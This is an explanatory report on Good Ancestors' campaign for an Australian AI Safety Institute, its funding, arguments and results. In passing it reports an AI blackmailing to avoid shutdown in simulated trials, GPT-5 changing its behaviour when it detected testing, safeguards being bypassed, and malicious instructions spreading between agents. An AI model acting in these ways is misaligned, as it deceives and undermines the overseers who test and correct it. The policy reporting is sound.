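# Greg Sadler, Good Ancestors and the campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute

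## What is Good Ancestors, and who is Greg Sadler?

Good Ancestors is a small Australian charity, led by Greg Sadler, that advocates policies to reduce global catastrophic risks such as pandemics and dangerous artificial intelligence. From 2023 it organised open letters, submissions and lobbying for a government AI safety institute to test advanced AI systems and advise officials about them, and for a law imposing duties on the companies that build and use high-risk AI. The Australian government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. On 10 November 2026 the government announced six safety and security duties for the companies that make the most capable AI models, with a regulator to enforce them.

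### The charity

Good Ancestors grew out of a project by Nathan Ashby, a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2021 Alexander's grant programme, ACX Grants, funded Ashby to begin policy work in Australia. Ashby's team worked on pandemic preparedness, tax deductions for charitable gifts and AI safety. By early 2024 Ashby was recommending that the next grant go to a colleague, Greg Sadler, at Good Ancestors. Scene Wiki's *Greg Sadler*, an archive of passages from the blog, includes the 2024 and 2025 announcements. The 2025 announcement's only explanation of how Ashby's project became the charity is "it's complicated".

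The charity was previously called Good Ancestors Policy. Australians for AI Safety's May 2025 press release, *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, still used that name in its contact details. Good Ancestors' *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*, published later that year, used the shorter name. The legal entity kept the longer one. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd*, a copy of data from the national charities register as of June 2026, lists it as a registered charity in Parkdale, a suburb of Melbourne.

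The accounts in that entry, which are for 2023, show revenue of A$695,000, of which only A$27,000 came from donations, and spending of A$146,000. That left the organisation with A$700,000 in assets, enough for almost five years at that rate of spending. It had one full-time-equivalent employee and six volunteers.

A second charity, The Good Ancestors Project, has nearly the same name. It has its own registration and website, and its stated beneficiaries are other charities, according to CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd*. The two are plainly connected: they appear to share directors, and The Good Ancestors Project's *Good Ancestors Office Fundraiser*, a sale of spare office furniture to raise money for other funds, gave a contact address at goodancestors.org.au. But they file separate accounts, and the Project's income is not part of the campaign's income.

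The charity's staff has grown since 2023. In a 2025 profile on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, Good Ancestors named three people besides Sadler: Nathan Sherburn; Luke Freeman, a former chief executive of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity; and Emily Grundy, who had researched AI governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Recent grants had paid to hire Freeman and Grundy. Good Ancestors said in the same profile that about 80 per cent of its effort goes to AI safety and the rest to pandemics and other disasters.

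The charity describes its purpose somewhat differently to different audiences. The May 2025 release, written for journalists and ministers, describes it as "improving long-term outcomes" through practical recommendations. *Help shape Australia's AI laws*, a notice for a workshop run with a local effective altruism group, describes it as "dedicated to reducing existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second better explains why a body with a handful of staff would put most of its time into AI.

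### Sadler's career

Sadler, the chief executive, spent about 15 years in the Australian public service before taking up advocacy. This included senior work on catastrophic risk reduction, the COVID-19 response, cyber and critical infrastructure security, and counter-terrorism, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Sadler also worked as a senior political adviser. This background is useful for persuading a department to adopt a proposal, because advisers and officials decide what reaches a minister and in what form.

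It also shows in Sadler's arguments, which tend to treat AI as a security problem. Sadler writes regularly for *The Strategist*, a national security publication. After Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, Sadler suggested in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that "security" was perhaps the better word from the start. Sadler does not oppose the AI industry as such. A June 2025 article, "An Australian home for AI", argued for investment in energy and simpler regulation so that Australia could host more data centres.

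Sadler also sits on the boards or advisory boards of four other charities: Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risk; ALLFED, which works on how to feed people after a global disaster; Ashgro, which provides administrative support to AI safety projects; and Effective Altruism Australia. Effective altruism is a movement that, according to CivicGraph, advocates using evidence and reason to find the interventions that do the most good. During the 2010s, many of its members concluded that preventing human extinction was among the best uses of a donor's money, and they ranked AI high among the possible causes of extinction.

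### How it works on government

Good Ancestors first looks for an issue where change would matter a great deal, a way for a small charity to contribute, and a "policy window", meaning conditions that make change possible. In practice, these windows have been fairly ordinary political events, such as a department opening a consultation, an election falling due or a new minister taking over. Australians for AI Safety, a public coalition that Good Ancestors coordinates and Sadler represents as spokesperson, sent an open letter on Tim Ayres's first day as industry minister in May 2025.

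Once the staff have found a window, they review research and proposals and adapt them to Australian conditions. More recently they have also produced their own research, partly for its direct use and partly, the charity says, "to boost credibility". One result was the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey in which 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law judged whether existing government measures could cope with five threats from AI, ranging from software agents that bungle their tasks to systems that escape human control. Good Ancestors published the survey on 19 August 2025. Ten days later it used the results in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, which was consulting on the next stage of the national cyber security strategy. The timing illustrates how the charity works, but it is also a reason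 to treat the numbers with some care, because the group running the survey wanted to use the results in its advocacy.

Good Ancestors applies two kinds of pressure. It calls the first, public campaigning through the media and allied organisations, its "outside game". Before the 2025 federal election, according to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, the charity spent several months coordinating an open letter, a scorecard of where the candidates in each electorate stood on AI safety, and a tool for writing to those who had not replied. By the coalition's count, tens of thousands of people used the scorecard. At the workshop with the effective altruists on a government consultation about high-risk AI, Sadler explained the proposals and handed out draft materials so attendees could write their own submissions.

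Good Ancestors' allies now also include church groups, trade unions, animal advocates and youth organisations. Two regional bodies of the Uniting Church in Australia, one covering Queensland and the other Victoria and Tasmania, offered their members postcards about AI and a ready-made email to Senator Ayres.

The "inside game" is direct contact with ministers, members of parliament, their advisers and departmental officials. Good Ancestors said in 2025 that its meetings with elected officials had risen roughly tenfold in a year and now included more senior ministers. Sadler has also testified before the Senate. This direct contact and the charity's public campaigning are meant to reinforce each other, and the charity says they do. It reports that officials in meetings mention hearing "similar" ideas from other people, which it takes as an "echo" of its public campaigning.

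Other groups repeating a campaign's message is evidence that the message has spread, but it can make the movement sound larger than it is. The Uniting Church's appeal named three partners, all connected to Sadler. He runs Good Ancestors, speaks for Australians for AI Safety and has a board or advisory role at Global Shield. An official who heard from all three would have heard from fewer than three independent groups. The churchgoers who sent the postcards, however, were voters with no stake in the charity.

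### Money and independence

Donations to Good Ancestors are not tax-deductible. According to Good Ancestors Policy's *Donation FAQs*, Australian law does not allow deductions for gifts to charities that tackle existential risks or protect future generations, and the charity hopes this will change. It has lobbied for wider deductibility, from which it stands to benefit. Australia also has few large philanthropists, and most foreign funders of this kind of work focus on the United States, so the charity depends on a small number of grants.

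The largest grants to Good Ancestors that donors have made public came from Open Philanthropy, a big American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy* records two grants totalling US$582,000 over two years, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy*, which compiles such records, dates them to December 2024 and gives a slightly lower total of US$580,236. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a single grant of US$523,800, probably the larger of the two.

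ACX Grants has given less, but repeatedly. After Ashby's 2021 grant, it awarded Sadler US$65,000 in 2024 and the same sum in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications in the 2025 round. Alexander's stated reasons were that the charity was bringing concern about existential risk into Australian AI policy, and that Australia was a good base for building influence among the Pacific island nations, which are tiny but each have a vote at the United Nations. The British government's AI institute also paid for some of the charity's research on novel AI risks.

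Good Ancestors says it does not want more than half of its funding to come from any single donor. It presents this partly as a selling point, since each dollar from a small donor then "unlocks" another from a large one. If Open Philanthropy's money arrived evenly, it came to US$291,000 a year. To stay within its limit, the charity had to raise at least that much elsewhere, and a grant of US$65,000 covers less than a quarter of that amount.

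According to their published descriptions, the large grants support advocacy against catastrophic risk in general, without prescribing a particular bill or institution. The funders had worried about AI for years, and they picked a charity whose views were already close to their own. Their money sustains a group that puts catastrophic AI risk first, while people who would rank copyright, discrimination or jobs higher have to look elsewhere for support. The limit of one half protects Good Ancestors from dependence on a single donor, but much less from dependence on several donors who think alike. Sadler's seat at Effective Altruism Australia and Freeman's years at Giving What We Can also place the charity's leadership in the same circle as its backers.

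Good Ancestors received a research grant from the UK institute, which its campaign held up as an example for Australia to follow. The grant is relevant to anyone weighing the campaign's praise for the institute. Britain seems unlikely to have been buying an advocate, though, because it had little to gain from an Australian institute beyond a partner to share the work.

### What an AI safety institute does

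An AI safety institute tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises its national government. It focuses mainly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make these models. By August 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had moved to create institutes, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024).

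The Australian campaigners most readily cite the UK institute, which dates from 2023. It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). Its work covers two broad areas. The first is how a model could help someone with bad intentions, which includes published research on how AI will change crime. The second is loss of control, such as whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself without their help. Sadler says these priorities changed little when the institute was renamed in 2025.

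Testers need access from the company to examine a model properly. Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland researcher who welcomed the Australian announcement, said that the new institute's staff would have to "negotiate with AI companies for access and transparency". A regulator, by contrast, has the legal power to require a company to hand over information, order it to change what it is doing and penalise it for refusing. The UK institute has none of these powers. If it finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, it can tell the company and ministers, who decide what happens next.

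An institute therefore provides knowledge but cannot compel anyone to act on it, so the campaign also asked for a law. The Australian government at first took up only the institute. A ministerial spokesperson told ABC News that the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) would test, monitor and advise on gaps in regulation "if and as they emerge". In May 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, defended the decision not to have a single AI regulator by saying that AI would run through "every single part of our economy", as reported in MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). On this view, existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields.

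## How did the campaign argue for an AI safety institute from 2023 to 2025?

### The 2023 letter

The campaign did not begin by asking for an institute. On 1 June 2023 the Australian government opened a consultation on how to regulate AI, with comments due by 26 July. A few days before the deadline, Good Ancestors launched the Australians for AI Safety website with an open letter to Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), an announcement to the effective altruism community, the signatories asked Husic for four things:

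- to recognise that AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction
- to address these uncertain risks alongside the known ones
- to work with other countries on international governance
- to support research into AI safety.

Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence at Deakin University, signed the letter. The Australians for AI Safety press release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, did not give the number of signatories. It mentioned only as background that Britain and others were proposing a government laboratory and Australia was not. In November 2025 Australians for AI Safety described the new institute as a response to calls "dating back to 2023". Some people may well have called for an institute in 2023, but the letter's four requests did not include one.

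In the release, Sadler accused Husic of dismissing catastrophic harms as "darkly negative". Dynamic Business and the radio reporter Mulheron (2023) repeated the phrase, but both relied on the campaign's spokesperson for it and neither said when Husic used it. *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network* records what Husic said on breakfast television when the consultation opened. The host began with a warning from leading AI scientists about extinction, but Husic talked about automated decisions and Robodebt, the government's unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. He neither dismissed nor addressed the risk of extinction.

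Good Ancestors also ran workshops to help people write submissions. About 50 people had attended by the time of the launch. Roughly 75 per cent told the organisers they were likely to make a submission, and roughly 70 per cent said they would have been unlikely to make one without the workshop. If all 50 answered and then did as they predicted, the workshops added between about 23 and 35 submissions, a useful number for a small charity.

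One commenter, apparently an organiser, wrote under the announcement that on its current course Australia was "essentially certain" to be a sceptical voice in international negotiations. But in November 2023 Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit, which acknowledged that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This met much of the letter's first request. Australia may have signed without the letter, since nearly all of the 28 signatories did so without one from Good Ancestors.

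### The Senate inquiry

By 2024 the campaign could point to Britain's institute as a model. In March the Senate set up a committee on the adoption of AI. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) summarises the charity's submission, which proposed an institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on their safety and work with its counterparts overseas. The charity also wanted import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, because someone could use it to make a dangerous pathogen.

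More than 40 experts made a separate joint submission as Australians for AI Safety, also asking for an institute. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists 245 submissions. Besides these two, they include submissions from Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests AI models, and from Bridget Loughhead, Yanni Kyriacos, Michael Kerrison and Hunter Jay, all of whom the campaign quoted in its press releases. People and groups connected to the campaign were well represented, but they made up a small part of the list, which also included nurses' unions and music publishers.

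Sadler gave evidence to senators on 16 August 2024 with Soroush Pour, the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence. Australia already had a National AI Centre, but its job was to promote AI adoption. Sadler told the senators "you can see why they have that competing requirement with safety", and asked for a separate institute "on the UK model" to deal with the risks of the next generation of AI models. Australians for AI Safety reported that when David Pocock, an independent senator, heard what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, he replied, "That seems very doable to me". Sadler and Pour answered five further questions from the senators in writing within a fortnight, including one on how to fund and structure an institute and another comparing Canadian and European AI laws.

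Microsoft's Lee Hickin spoke in favour of an institute at the same hearing. Some supporters had a commercial interest. Pour's company was already in the "powerful new export industry" that he said an institute would help create, and Microsoft had little to lose by supporting an institute without regulatory powers.

*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) quoted Sadler's evidence and recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. The committee also cited the charity's submission on catastrophic risk in *Chapter 2* (Parliament of Australia), but neither major party took a position on an institute.

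### The budget and the election

In January 2025, Good Ancestors asked the Treasury for A$8 million to A$50 million a year for the institute. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) presented the institute largely as an economic measure. The charity said AI could add between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to the economy by 2030, provided people trusted it enough to use it. It also said the global market for testing and assuring AI systems might reach $276 billion by 2030, and argued that Australia's experience in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity would help the country win a share. The institute got no money until the government's mid-year budget update that December.

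The next open letter, on 24 March 2025, was addressed to whoever won the coming federal election. It asked for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act, the campaign's name for a law putting mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The signatories included Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, and Paul Salmon, who studies how people and complex systems fail. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) compared AI to aviation and argued that people will not use a new technology until someone has checked it.

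Anyone could sign, and by 7 April more than 200 "experts, public figures, and concerned citizens" had, according to Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025). By mid-May the campaign said "hundreds" had signed. Neither figure separates the experts from the citizens. The campaign also held an online town hall on 9 April. David Shoebridge of the Greens agreed to attend, and the organisers invited Husic and his Liberal counterpart, Sussan Ley.

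Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the parties' answers on the election scorecard a few days before the vote:

| Party or candidate | Position on the institute and the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Greens, Animal Justice Party, Indigenous-Aboriginal Party, Trumpet of Patriots | Supported both |
| David Pocock and some other independents | Supported both |
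| Libertarian Party | Generally opposed, calling them "government schemes" |
| Liberal–National Coalition | Criticised Labor's inaction but took no clear position |
| Labor | No clear position |

The campaign had hoped that a close election would give the smaller parties some bargaining power, but Labor won a large majority in the lower house. Almost none of the support shown on the scorecard came from Labor, which would decide whether to create the institute.

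### New ministers and a new model

Husic lost the industry portfolio after the election. On 14 May 2025 the campaign sent the letter to his successor, Tim Ayres, and copied in the new assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. The letter kept the same two requests but tied them to the government's interest in productivity. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, wanted Australia to use more AI, and the campaign said distrust was hindering this. An accompanying white paper from Good Ancestors added smaller proposals, such as hosting the next international AI summit and revising Australia's voluntary safety standard.

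On 8 August 2025 the charity used OpenAI's release of GPT-5 to make the same case. OpenAI had said the model might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The UK institute had found several ways around the model's safeguards, one of which defeated every layer of protection and was still being patched. Outside researchers had found that GPT-5 could detect testing and change its behaviour. Good Ancestors argued that Australia had no experts of its own to examine such risks, and Sadler said the government had "its head in the sand".

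Ayres and Charlton (2025) made the first public commitment to an institute on 25 November, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*.

### Did Australia break a promise?

From August 2024, the campaign argued most often that Australia had already promised an institute. Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, and the campaign said the participants had "committed" in it to "create or expand AI safety institutes". By March 2025 the campaign was also saying that Australia was "the only signatory" that had not kept its promise.

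The quoted words do come from the declaration, but as part of a statement of support. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the signatories "support existing and ongoing efforts" by participants "to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". A country can support such efforts without starting one, and it can choose a research programme over an institute. The annex, published as the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is no firmer. Leaders "commend" the work of creating institutes and state a "shared ambition" to build an international network.

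Officials in Canberra seem to have read it the same way at the time. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced that Australia would join the network and that the department would coordinate Australia's part. The announcement did not mention a new institute. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, also described the 2024 commitment as a commitment to join the network.

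Ministers later adopted the campaign's account of what Australia had agreed to. At the press conference transcribed in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025), Charlton said, "In 2024, the Australian government committed to establish an AI Safety Institute," and Ayres called it a commitment that Australia had signed up to in Seoul. Husic may have given an undertaking in Seoul that went beyond the text. But by November 2025 the ministers had a good reason to describe the institute as a promise kept, so their account is weak evidence of what Australia agreed to eighteen months earlier.

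The "only signatory" claim is weaker still. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, including France, Germany and Italy. Only six of the signatories were on the campaign's August 2024 list of countries moving to create institutes, and four of those six were on its April 2025 list. The campaign never named an institute in Germany or Italy. If it counted other bodies doing related work in those countries, as the declaration allows, Australia could have pointed to its own public research on AI and would no longer have been the exception. In the May 2025 release the claim became "every Seoul-signatory except Australia", which is even harder to defend because 27 countries signed the summit's second statement, including Rwanda, Nigeria and Ukraine.

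The campaign had a fair complaint. Australia had joined a network of safety institutes without having one, and for more than a year its ministers did not say what they intended to do about it. "Broken promise" was a less accurate description than "unfinished business", but it was a better slogan, and it left the government with the awkward task of explaining the difference between supporting efforts and making its own.

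### Would an institute make people use AI?

The campaign's economic argument was that Australians distrust AI, so they are slow to use it, and this costs the economy money. An institute would show that someone competent was checking the technology, so people would trust it more and use it more.

Good Ancestors did not have to persuade ministers that low trust was slowing AI adoption. In its 2023 discussion paper, the government had already given low trust as one reason for Australia's slow adoption. In May 2024, months before the pre-budget submission, Husic called it "a key handbrake on adoption" in a speech quoted in Copyright Agency's *Industry Minister* (2024). The campaign's contribution was to propose an institute as the way to build trust.

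The economic estimates are less certain. They range widely, from A$45 billion to A$600 billion, because they come from several forecasts. The campaign nevertheless used the top figure in the title of its town hall announcement. The pre-budget submission also put the institute's cost at between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of everything AI might add to the economy, but most of that value would arrive with or without an institute.

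A better starting point is another figure in the submission, from the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. The council estimated that fast adoption would be worth 156 per cent more a year by 2030 than slow adoption. If slow adoption is worth A$45 billion, fast adoption is worth about A$115 billion, or A$70 billion more. An institute costing A$50 million a year would pay for itself by closing less than a thousandth of that gap. This low threshold is the best part of the economic case, but the campaign lacked evidence that an institute would close any of the gap.

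The campaign relied on surveys of Australians' trust in AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that only about a third of Australians trusted AI systems. Melbourne Business School reports from the same study that 83 per cent would be more willing to trust AI given assurances such as international standards and monitoring for accuracy. Only 30 per cent thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. The University of Queensland (2026) found that nine in ten Australians said a set of safeguards would increase their trust.

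The Queensland result concerned mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It is sometimes taken as support for an institute, but most of these safeguards need a law. The university is also close to the campaign. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher there, was a contact for the 2023 letter and had a Good Ancestors email address, and the campaign has quoted or hosted at least two of his colleagues. However, the Melbourne study points in the same direction, so this connection is not a reason to dismiss the numbers.

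The larger problem is that people were predicting their own behaviour in a situation they had not faced. It is easy to say yes to a safeguard in a survey, and hardly anyone will say that more testing would make them trust a product less. More trust also doesn't necessarily mean more use. Gillespie and colleagues found that half of Australians already used AI regularly, but fewer trusted it. Ayres likewise said that Australians were apprehensive about AI but also "big adopters". People use things they distrust when those things are convenient or their employer expects it.

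An institute can also reassure people only if they know it exists. The Minderoo Foundation (2026) found in February 2026 that just 9 per cent of Australians had heard of the AISI or the National AI Plan, the government's AI policy of December 2025. Rules may reassure people more. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on a survey of more than 2,300 people in which 70 per cent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. That figure reflects only what people said they would do, and it concerns rules rather than an institute.

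The more plausible route is through businesses. Jisoo Kim, who advises companies on adopting AI and spoke at the town hall, compared AI to a car, which the buyer does not have to crash-test. A hospital or bank might buy an AI system because a competent public body had tested the underlying model, even if its customers had never heard of that body. But cars, like aircraft, must pass safety checks before anyone can sell them, so both of the campaign's favourite comparisons are arguments for the AI Act, with the institute in a supporting role.

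### Security and sovereignty

Sadler made a different case to national security readers in The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published on 8 April 2025. The United States was deregulating its technology companies and racing China to build AI that could match human thinking. Sadler concluded that frontier AI companies were now less likely to address dangers such as cyber attacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control themselves. He argued that Australia therefore needed its own expertise. Other countries had used dependency as "a bargaining chip" in other areas of security, he wrote, and Australia still had time to avoid this with AI.

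GPT-5 is a useful test of that argument. Britain's testers found weaknesses in the model's safeguards, OpenAI published the finding, and Good Ancestors quoted it in a press release almost immediately. Australia got the information for free. But an ally may not always share so freely, and it will not test what matters only to Australia, such as how a model might be used against an Australian power grid. Someone in Canberra also has to understand the results well enough to advise a minister. These are good reasons for having a technical team, though not necessarily one as large as Britain's.

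An institute would reduce Australia's reliance on the British government but not on companies such as OpenAI, whose cooperation the institute's staff would still need.

Sadler also argued that an institute was politically safer than a law. In a March 2025 submission, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had urged President Trump to bring Australia's rules on payments for news into a trade dispute. It had also complained about Australia's proposed regulation of high-risk AI. Sadler still thought an AI Act had "policy merit", but warned that it might face "a rocky political path". He argued that an institute would let Australia act at once "without these political risks".

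This was probably right. The association was objecting to laws, which cost its members money, whereas Microsoft had told the Senate it wanted Australia to have an institute. But the institute carried little trade risk because it could not make an American company do anything. That was a weakness if, as Sadler himself worried, the companies were becoming less likely to deal with dangers themselves. The argument also gave a cautious government a reason to grant the campaign's first request and put off the second.

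## Did Australia build the institute the campaign asked for?

### The announcement and the campaign's reply

Ayres announced the AISI at a press conference on 25 November 2025. It would be part of the industry department, test and monitor AI models, and advise the government where its laws or expertise fell short. Ayres expected it to be running "early in 2026". Charlton argued for an institute rather than writing rules first, saying that any rules made that day would be out of date within a year, while an institute could keep learning.

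In the written announcement, Ayres and Charlton made a stronger promise, that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". That sounds like a regulator's job, and unions seem to have read it that way. A union representative quoted in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* welcomed the institute's ability to "hold developers accountable". The government did not give the institute legal powers to do so, and by July 2026 Charlton was saying that it worked with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

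On the day of the announcement, Australians for AI Safety called the institute a "great start" and set out what it would need to succeed. Noetel wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI safety and had "credibility in Silicon Valley". Saeri wanted a mission centred on risks of severe or catastrophic harm, and enough money to hire sought-after specialists and pay for the computing needed to examine frontier models.

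### Leadership and staff

The institute opened late. Its head, Kate Conroy, started work in May 2026, and at the end of that month the department would say only that the institute would be "operational soon" (ABC News, 2026). By mid-July the institute was open and had begun testing models.

Conroy is a philosopher and an air force reservist. She leads the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI and helped introduce the first AI system to run live on one of its aircraft, a maritime patrol plane. Before that, she was chief scientist at a defence research centre for autonomous systems and wrote rules for the Queensland government on assessing the risks of its own AI. A framework she co-wrote for governments using AI became the national standard in 2024.

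Conroy's record is strong, but it differs from the one Noetel described. She has worked mainly on how soldiers and public servants should use AI, and much less on what the most advanced models can do or how companies train them. CW, who broke the news of her appointment, called her "very qualified" in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, but thought that choosing her over someone from industry or with deep technical expertise showed what the government wanted from the job. Her experience of checking autonomous systems before people rely on them is still useful for an institute that studies AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision. She also knows how to get a government to adopt a standard, a skill that an institute without legal powers depends on.

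The people under Conroy are closer to what the campaign asked for. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney in July 2026, Charlton said the team includes experts who have worked at the UK institute and at Google DeepMind, a leading frontier AI company, but did not say how many. Paul Salmon, an expert on accidents who had signed the campaign's March 2025 letter, was to start that month as the research lead for safety science. He also comes from outside frontier AI. His appointment means that at least one of the campaign's supporters now helps choose what the institute studies.

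In late 2025 Good Ancestors asked 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy what would draw them, or people like them, to work at the institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that 67.9 per cent named strong international connections, the most popular answer. Ninety per cent said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker. That is a concern for an institute inside a government department, although the recruits from Britain and DeepMind still joined. Cyber Daily did not say how the charity recruited its respondents. If many came through its own contacts, as seems likely, they may differ from Australian AI specialists in general. As potential employees, they also had good reason to ask for good conditions.

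### Mission

The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three broad goals: testing new models and applications, helping regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks and harms, and shaping AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. The National AI Plan also requires the institute to cover "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses AI in a workplace, a bank or a government office.

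Saeri had asked for something narrower, as had Noetel, who argued that other parts of government already dealt with current risks. The privacy commissioner can already pursue companies that misuse personal data, and the consumer regulator can pursue those that mislead customers. Neither has a team that could find out whether a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon. If the AISI spends its time on matters that other agencies can handle, the work only it can do may not get done.

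Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, argued for a broader mission in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). She pointed out that Australians already face fake nude images, cloned voices, more convincing scams, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. She also raised inequality and the concentration of power in a few companies, which testing a model for dangerous abilities would not reveal. At the July forum where Charlton spoke, Conroy said she planned to address both kinds of risk, with attention to harms to the most vulnerable people.

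Good Ancestors' own survey mostly supports Conroy. Asked what the institute's mission should be, 58.2 per cent of respondents chose both catastrophic risks and broader problems such as privacy and bias. Another 30.6 per cent wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, the narrow mission Saeri had called for, and 11.2 per cent wanted only the broader harms. If the charity's recruiting skewed the sample, it probably did so towards people worried about catastrophe, so support for the narrow mission among AI specialists generally may be lower. But almost nine in ten respondents wanted catastrophic risk somewhere in the mission, and they did not have to choose what to drop if money ran short. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the institute would have to make that kind of choice.

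The research the institute has described so far leans towards frontier AI. One project, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, studies what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared it to traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in a jam. A business might use one agent to negotiate contracts and another to manage deliveries, and a malicious instruction given to one could spread to other agents without any single company seeing the whole problem. The two institutes are developing a framework to help researchers and officials understand such risks.

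The other project is on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads the project with help from the AISI and British partners. It aims to find ways for people to oversee and check very capable systems at scale, and Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

The speech was a sign of how far the government had moved. In 2023 Husic had passed over a television host's question about extinction. Three years later Charlton spent much of a speech on AI systems that cheat and deceive. In a simulated office, one of them resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials when it had information that an executive meant to shut it down. Charlton also stated the campaign's concerns clearly, saying that the greatest frontier risk was that systems would pursue goals different from those their makers intended.

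The AISI's testing is harder to judge. Charlton said it was already testing frontier models with technical partners but did not name the models or say what access the companies had given. Its partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. Australia also takes part in joint tests with other members of the international network, including one on whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. The institute says it collaborates with frontier AI companies under memorandums of understanding. Such agreements depend on goodwill, so a company can stop answering the institute's questions. This could change under the regulator that the government announced in November 2026, which will work with the AISI.

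In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. According to Charlton, these give the AISI access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence about the risks of advanced AI. This access may matter more to a small institute than anything it can do alone. The UK institute was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from public release because of its dangers, and Australia could not have repeated that work in 2026. The agreements also make Australia more dependent on Britain, although Sadler had argued for an institute partly to reduce such dependence.

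Australia now has the separate safety body that Sadler asked senators for, but the industry department runs it alongside the National AI Centre, which promotes adoption. This is consistent with the British model, since the UK institute is also part of a government department. The risk is that a minister responsible for the growth of the AI industry also oversees the people who might report problems with it. Charlton answers that safety and innovation are "partners". The campaign can't easily object to that, because it made the same argument about trust.

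### Money

The AISI's budget is small. The Australian Government put it at A$29.8 million over four years in its December 2025 budget update, or about A$7.5 million a year on average, while reported totals range from A$29.4 million to A$29.9 million. In the same update, the government gave A$24 million over three years to a single paper mill. The institute gets A$3.6 million in the financial year 2025–26, A$10.5 million in 2026–27, A$7.8 million in 2027–28 and A$8.0 million in 2028–29, then A$7.9 million a year. Its funding falls by about a quarter after its first full year, when a new organisation would normally be growing.

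There is little sign that the government has added to this funding since. In July 2026 Weatherall was still using a total of A$29.4 million. White's report on the November announcements, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, mentioned a role for the AISI but no new money.

| Institute or proposal | A$ million a year |
|---|---|
| AISI, average over the first four years | 7.5 |
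| Good Ancestors' request to the Treasury, January 2025 | 8 to 50 |
| Canada's institute | about 10 |
| Level below which most survey respondents would not join the AISI | 10 |
| Singapore's institute | about 11 |
| Kate Chaney's proposal | 100 |
| UK institute (£66 million) | about 130 |

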